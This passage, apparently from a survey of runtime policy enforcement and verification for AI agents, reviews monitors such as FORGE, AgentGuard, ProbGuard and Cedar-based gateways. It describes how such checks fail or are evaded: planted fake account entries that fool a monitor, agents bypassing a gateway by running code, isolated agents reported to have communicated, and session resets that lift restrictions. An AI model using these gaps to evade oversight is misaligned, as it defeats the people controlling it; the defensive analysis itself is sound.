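When several policies apply to an action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. For 20 policies with a score of 0.05 each, it gives a 64% probability of at least one violation. The true probability is 5% if all 20 depend on the same fact, and 100% if no two violations coincide.

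*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming independence by computing the highest risk that any correlation would allow. In its example, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with a second file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and sends everything to an outsider. The chance of a leak is 27.2% if the risks are independent and 30% in the worst case, so a monitor that blocks at 30% would allow the action under the first estimate and block it under the second. The gap can be much wider if the agent runs the redaction tool twice. Assuming independence, both runs would fail 1% of the time, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

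Kaptein and colleagues also want to limit the expected number of violations across all of an organisation's agents. Their formula counts only the score of each task's last step, so it can miss violations in earlier steps. If the agent at the bank emails the law firm and then saves a note as its last step, the sensitivity rule gives that last step a score of 0 and the email doesn't count towards the limit.

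The paper contains no experiments and no proof that an organisation would stay within its limit. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is building a system of this kind. The system's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not how probable a violation is. Turning them into probabilities would require many recorded paths with the violations marked. The framework also assumes that agents don't plan ways to get around the rules, which Kaptein and colleagues call a fragile assumption.

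### History rules in use

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that puts rules of this kind into practice. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the later events it may have influenced. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted material and secret data may have influenced it, however many steps lie in between. FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided it intercepts every relevant action and records the influences correctly.

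On AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent, Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules. The agent used GPT-4o, and the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as an extra defence:

| Rules | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |
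| Check the origin of each action's target and whether the user requested the action | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The first set of rules hinders the agent so much because almost every task involves reading something untrusted, and the agent can't undo that. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent inspect untrusted data in a separate, confined path, which keeps its main path clean. History rules can also help an agent finish its work. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of successful tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the agent received an explanation when it broke a booking rule and could correct its mistake.

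An attacker can mislead a monitor by planting false entries in the history it checks. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor that flags payments to anyone who hasn't appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. When they planted one line that looked like an account entry for the attacker, the monitor passed 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting only account numbers returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the other results stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

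Kekatos and colleagues could not use AgentDojo to test rules that require an approval, because none of the 6,899 runs they examined includes an approval. Replaying these runs also doesn't show how an agent would react to being blocked.

### AgentGuard: estimating where the agent is heading

A rule about paths has to say in advance which sequences are forbidden. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, instead estimates how likely the agent is to fail from its current state, using a model learned while the agent works. (The adaptive shields described earlier learn models of the environment in a similar way.)

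A developer first defines a small number of states and actions. AgentGuard logs each transition between states, counts how often each action leads to each outcome, and uses these frequencies as the probabilities in a Markov decision process (MDP). A background program regularly passes the current MDP to the model checker Storm, which calculates quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps. If a result crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or start an automatic response.

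Suppose an agent that repairs software is in the state "try to fix the bug". Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.80, leads to another attempt with probability 0.15 and fails for good with probability 0.05. The probability F of eventual failure includes failures after any number of retries:

F = 0.05 + 0.15F, so F = 0.05/0.85 ≈ 0.059

If new data change the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, F rises to 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.143. The risk per attempt doubles, but the overall risk grows by a factor of 2.4 because the agent also makes more attempts. With a limit of 0.10 on F, the agent could work alone under the first model but not under the second. The system might then automatically restrict the agent, for example by requiring approval for every change to the code. Koohestani leaves the choice of response to the user.

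AgentGuard's analysis runs in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for it. AgentGuard can warn that a series of actions is going badly, but unlike FORGE, it isn't guaranteed to stop the next action.

Koohestani proposes using the *maximum* probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix a bug, but in an MDP this is the probability of success if the agent always makes the best choice. In the paper's illustration, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If searching led to a fix in 60% of cases and the alternative in 20%, the maximum would be 60%, but the agent's actual success rate would be 50%. For a safety limit, the maximum probability of *failure* is the cautious measure.

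### What confidence bounds would add

Storm's answer is correct for the estimated model, but the estimates may be wrong. AgentGuard uses the observed frequencies without any margin for error, so it would give 0.059 after 20 attempts or after 2,000. The table shows 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the same example, based on the attempts that ended in success or failure:

| Attempts observed | Failures among those that ended | Estimate | 95% interval |
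|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 0.1% to 28.7% |
| 200 | 10 of 170 | 5.9% | 2.9% to 10.6% |
| 2,000 | 100 of 1,700 | 5.9% | 4.8% to 7.1% |

A cautious system would compare the top of the interval with the limit, as the robust shields do. With a limit of 10%, the agent would still need supervision after 200 attempts but not after 2,000. Bounds would also prevent overreactions. If 2 of the next 14 completed attempts failed, the estimate would be 14.3%, but the interval would run from 1.8% to 42.8%, so the agent may not have become worse.

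The problem is most serious for rare events. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) points out that a possible transition may never appear in the data. If 30 runs contain no failure, the observed frequency is zero, but the 95% interval for the failure probability extends to 11.6%.

As with the robust shields, all the intervals in a model must be correct at once. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) handles this by dividing the permitted error among the intervals. With 20 unknown probabilities, each interval needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% confidence overall.

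### When the agent changes or the states hide too much

Confidence intervals assume that the agent's behaviour stays the same while the data accumulate. If someone updates the language model after 2,000 attempts and the agent switches to the worse probabilities, the earlier successes keep the estimated risk too low. If all attempts count equally, the estimate reaches 0.10 only after about 2,300 more attempts, although the true risk has been 0.143 since the update.

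Using only recent attempts would reveal the change sooner but widen the intervals. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar choice, in which lower confidence in the initial estimates gives new data more influence. Koohestani mentions methods for environments that change, but describes AgentGuard's estimates only as observed frequencies.

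More data can't fix a model whose states leave out something important. Suppose easy and hard bugs are equally common, and the agent eventually fails on 1% of the easy ones and 10.8% of the hard ones. If the model has a single state for both, its failure probability is 5.9% for every bug, so the agent may work alone on hard bugs even though their failure rate exceeds the limit. An MDP also assumes that only the current state matters. If the agent's fifth attempt at a bug is much more likely to fail than its first, the model will be wrong unless the state includes the number of attempts. But every added detail splits the data among more states, so each probability is estimated from fewer observations.

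### How far researchers have tested this

The only evidence for AgentGuard is a demonstration on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. Koohestani connected the two and showed how AgentGuard could estimate the chance of a fix or detect an endless loop. The paper does not report how accurate the predictions were, how often they raised false alarms, how much computing time they took or whether they improved the agent's work. AgentGuard also rechecks the whole model each time, and Koohestani suggests future work on incremental verification, the approach Gordon developed for plans.

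The closest system with measured results is ProbGuard. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a *Markov chain*, which is like an MDP without separate choices of action, from recorded runs. They don't update it during operation, so their results say nothing about AgentGuard's ability to adapt. ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a limit. In tests with a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, it either stopped the robot or added a warning to the language model's prompt:

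| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest limit made it much safer, but the main drawback was that it completed fewer tasks. With the warning, the robot still completed most of the tasks it otherwise would have, but the model could ignore the warning, so it didn't restrict which actions the robot was allowed to take. In simulated driving with a limit of 0.3, ProbGuard gave up to 15.8 seconds' notice of a violation without false alarms. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios, and at 0.7 in all of them.

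Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 runs, but they calculate that the household models would need 530 to 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. So the tests show that a rough model can give useful warnings, but its probabilities have no formal guarantee. Larger tasks would add to the difficulty, and Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic agent tasks with hundreds of actions.

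## Practical obstacles: writing the rules, covering every action and paying for proofs

Before a company can use any of these systems, it has to turn its rules, which usually exist only in ordinary language, into a specification.

### Translating written rules into Cedar

Several recent tools translate such rules into Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar allows a request only if at least one *permit* rule matches it and no *forbid* rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. The language has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, these limits keep decisions fast and let a program convert the rules into a formula and analyse them mathematically.

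Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have language models write the Cedar rules. They start with the agent's instructions, its policy documents and descriptions of its tools. From the tool descriptions, a program generates a *schema*, which lists the tools that exist and the arguments they accept. Gemini 3 Pro then proposes rules, and two critics examine them:

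- The hard critic is a deterministic program. It checks that the rules have valid syntax, fit the schema, don't contradict each other and aren't vacuous (for example, because a condition can never hold).
- The soft critic is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a list of criteria.

Gemini 3 Pro revises the rules in response to both. Only the hard critic provides formal guarantees, and they cover the form of the rules. A language model checks whether the rules match the document's meaning, without a formal guarantee.

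Mondl and colleagues tested the result on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written 88 safety rules for it and programmed 23 of them by hand. The automatic translation covered more than those 23. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. The runs used three versions of the agent's tools, and these are the combined results for runs in which the agent tried to change a patient's record:

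| Type of task | Runs with an attempted change | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 (98%) |
| Designed to provoke violations | 99 | 99 (100%) |

The high block rates, which the paper presents as evidence of broad coverage, barely differ between ordinary and hostile tasks, and a single rule forbidding every change would have scored slightly higher. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user to confirm the patient's identity before any change, and the recorded runs probably seldom include that step. A live agent could ask for confirmation after being blocked, so the test doesn't measure how much useful work the rules would prevent.

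Comments in the published rules show several places where the translation departs from the written policy. Under the policy, the agent should check with the user before entering a duplicate, but the Cedar rule forbids all duplicates. An earlier rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 results per query, and someone had to choose that number. All three rules are well formed, so the hard critic has no basis for rejecting them.

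These departures mostly make the agent less useful, which can become a safety problem. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict, as pilots might with Auto GCAS. One precaution is to test a rule before enforcing it. AWS's documentation page *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that records what a new rule would have decided.

### A verified policy can still be the wrong policy

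Companies can already buy tools of this kind. AWS made Policy in AgentCore, part of its platform for running agents, generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against rules in the Cedar policy language. Customers can describe these rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar. Cedar Analysis then checks the rules for logical errors, such as a rule that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, or a ban that cancels out a permission.

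These checks can't resolve an ambiguous sentence. Suppose an administrator writes: "The agent may send confidential files to the accountant or the lawyer with a manager's approval." The approval could apply to both recipients or only to the lawyer:

| Recipient | Manager's approval | If approval applies to both | If approval applies only to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Yes | Allow | Allow |
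| Accountant | No | Block | **Allow** |
| Lawyer | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Lawyer | No | Block | Block |
| Anyone else | Yes or no | Block | Block |

Both versions use valid tools, allow some requests, block others and contain no contradictions, so the analysis reports no error in either. If the administrator meant the first but the language model produced the second, the agent can send the accountant confidential files without approval. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns customers about this pattern ("A or B and C") and about words such as "reasonable", which they must replace with a number.

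A solver can help with ambiguity if it has two versions of a policy to compare. Like Progent's solver, Cedar Analysis can determine whether one policy allows requests that another blocks. In an example from AWS, a shop bans bulk discounts for limited-edition products, then adds a condition that limits the ban to orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis finds that the new policy is more permissive.

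An administrator could compare several translations of one sentence in the same way. Each difference would give the administrator a concrete question, such as "May the agent send a file to the accountant without approval?", which is easier to answer than a question about a formula. This wouldn't catch a mistake that all the translations share.

Rules about sequences of actions leave even more room for misunderstanding. Cedar can't express them, as InfoQ (2026) explains, so AWS added a compatible language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example "no more than three transfers per hour", which could mean three per caller or three per account. Another rule blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but the translation counts failed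 attempts too. If a $30,000 transfer fails for technical reasons and the agent tries again, the rule blocks the second attempt even though no money has moved.

The translation program sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express, such as "always act in the customer's best financial interest", because a forced translation might pass validation and enforce the wrong thing. AWS returns each translated rule next to its original sentence and tells customers to compare the two, since validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

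### Duties and exceptions

Some rules require an agent to do something after an action, which a language of permissions and bans can't express directly. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, a system with a richer language for such rules ("deontic" refers to the logic of duties and permissions). One of their policies governs an agent that makes payments:

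- A ban: the agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- A permission that outranks the ban: it may do so with approval from the treasury.
- A duty: it must then file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days.
- A *dispensation*, which cancels a duty: no report is necessary if the recipient belongs to a legally exempt group.

AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a whole category. If an administrator bans access to health data and later registers genetic test results as a type of health data, the ban covers them without a new rule.

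Joshi and colleagues argue that languages such as Cedar can't express policies like the one for payments. They are right about the duty but overstate the problem with exceptions. A Cedar ban can include its own exceptions, and one of AWS's Dogwood rules forbids refunds over $500 unless a supervisor has approved the charge. But Cedar doesn't let another rule override a ban, so a project team can't add an exception without editing the company-wide rule.

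When an action creates a duty, such as filing a report, AgenticRei records the deadline before the agent sees the action's result, and alerts someone if the agent misses it. It can't make the agent file the report, for the same reason that blocking actions couldn't make the office agent send its invoice. A company could at least ban further payments while a report is overdue.

The prototype decides on each action in under 10 milliseconds, but Joshi and colleagues haven't measured how it affects attacks or task completion. The prototype also only simulates the check that an approval is genuine. Unlike Cedar, the language still lacks a tool that searches for conflicting rules before deployment. A company therefore has to choose between a more expressive language and one whose rules it can analyse better.

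### Actions that bypass the checker

Even a correct rule works only on actions that reach the checker. AWS's gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits, but an agent that can also run programs on a computer with internet access can bypass the gateway, as the office agent's web links bypassed the mail program. Engineers also cannot assume that a barrier works as intended. In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

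The best available way to cover every action is to start from an environment where the agent can do nothing and add permitted operations one at a time. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a program that does this for scripts. Normally, a script has all the permissions of the account that runs it, so a script meant to read one log file may be able to delete others. Rex runs scripts in a small language, Rhai, that has no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a file or restart a service only through an operation that Rex provides, and Rex checks each use against a Cedar policy. Coverage is complete as long as the agent has no other way to run code.

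Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent whose tasks keep changing will often need new capabilities, so this configuration work is ongoing.

A checker can also lose track of actions over time. Dogwood's rules consider only the current *session*, a series of requests with the same identifier. When an administrator adds or changes a history rule, AWS ends all open sessions under that policy, because it doesn't want to apply new rules to a history recorded under old ones. The agent then has to start a new session with an empty history. The effect depends on the rule:

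| Rule | Effect of an empty history |
|---|---|
| Send the file only if a manager approved it in the past hour | Stricter: the agent needs a new approval |
| Never message the traders after reading a merger file | Looser: the agent may message them again |
| Transfer no more than $50,000 in 12 hours | Looser: the total restarts at zero |

A language model may still have the merger file in its context when the new session starts. An administrator who tightens one rule could thus lift a restriction that the agent had already triggered under another rule. AWS warns that limits on the number of actions reset with each session, and that the caller chooses the session's identifier. Developers therefore need to prevent the agent from choosing it. The rules also can't take into account events from more than 24 hours ago, and they don't control requests between a gateway and tools in a different AWS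 account or region.

### What cheaper proofs change

The checker is also software, so it can contain bugs. Engineers could prove it correct, but such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI is quickly lowering the cost of proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

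There is too much proof text for people to review, but they don't have to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification.

The specification for these libraries was unusually easy to write, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every program. A rule such as "never leaks a confidential file" needs a separate definition for each company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB and within a model of the processor and operating system.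 A mail library could meet this standard and still send every file to the wrong person. The seL4 proof covers much more, showing that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable.

For an agent that changes, the savings apply mainly to the ordinary code around it, such as the gateway, the mail program or a monitor that switches to a backup controller. Developers have had good reason not to edit verified code, because any edit could require months of new proof work. If a language model can redo the proof, they can update that code more freely. The model could probably also handle the few proof tasks that Feng and colleagues had to complete by hand for their train.

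Writing proofs faster doesn't reduce the number of joint states that Gordon's method has to search, make a large neural network easier to verify, or show whether a shield's model of the environment is accurate. When an agent's permissions change during a task, the new proof has to be produced quickly as well as cheaply.

### How carefully people approve requests

Many of these systems refer doubtful cases to a person. The best data on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

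An experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic tested whether people would stop dangerous commands, and Hyrax, a software site, reports the results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Human testers, overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Human testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Human testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Automatic classifier | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

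The decline during a session suggests *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But even at the start, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some of them may not have recognised the danger.

Anthropic has made the classifier's "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscriptions. The classifier did far better than the testers, and its results didn't decline over a session. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a score of 89% is not a proof. An attacker who finds a type of command the classifier misses can use it repeatedly.

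People may make better decisions when they are asked to make fewer, larger ones. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. It still supports designs like Progent's, in which a person reviews only expansions (about 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' tests) instead of every action.

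Users also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder reports, citing an Anthropic study, that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Some of this trust may be justified, since users learn what the agent does well, but the set of allowed actions grows without anyone checking whether the original safety argument still applies.

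Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in financial companies and call it *authority creep*. A company introduces an agent as a pilot project, then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements and raises its spending limits. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but is still overseen like a pilot. In AgenticRei, the spending limit is part of the policy, so raising it leaves a record. Requiring a higher authority to approve the change is still future work.

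### Certifying a system that changes

A regulator has to approve aircraft, medical devices and other dangerous machines before anyone uses them. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) why this process works badly for systems that change. Certification usually assumes that engineers can list all the relevant hazards in advance and that the list stays the same for the system's life. But parts wear out, the surroundings change, and people use the system in ways its designers didn't expect.

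Testing can't easily make up for a missing proof. In aviation, catastrophic failures typically have to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence from flight records alone, an operator would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If an update changes the system's behaviour, the earlier hours may no longer count.

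Fisher and colleagues propose *self-certification*, in which the system keeps checking whether it is still within the limits of its regulatory approval. The system can't approve itself for new conditions. It carries the two models it uses for this check. The *safety model* contains the requirements and assumptions from the original certification, and the *self model* describes the system's parts and what they can currently do.

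In their example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once per second. In temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇≤1 means "within one second", the requirement is:

□ ◇≤1 send(flight status, user)

The self model states that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When sensors detect damage to the antenna, the drone updates its self model, and a monitor concludes that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. This may be a false alarm, because the formula implies only that the drone has lost at least one of the two abilities. The drone's decision-making program therefore investigates further. If only receiving has failed, the drone still meets the requirement. Otherwise, the program looks for another way to send the data, and if there is none, the drone may have to make an emergency landing.

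If a sensor that should report 20 times per second reports only 10 times, the system can easily detect the fault. A loss of calibration is harder to detect when the sensor still reports on time, and the system needs a description of plausible data to detect it.

The paper describes an architecture but doesn't test it. Fisher and colleagues suggest using a model checker to prove that the system responds safely to any combination of failures in the model. They also expect engineers to write the monitors by hand at first, because certification documents are long and informal. Language models could now help write the monitors, with the same risk of mistranslation as for office rules.

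For the office agent, self-certification would mean monitoring the assumptions behind the original proof. A monitor that checked each new address on the staff list would have detected the administrator's edit in March and could have suspended outgoing files until someone reviewed the change. It would also have needed access to the agent's web traffic to detect the web links in April.
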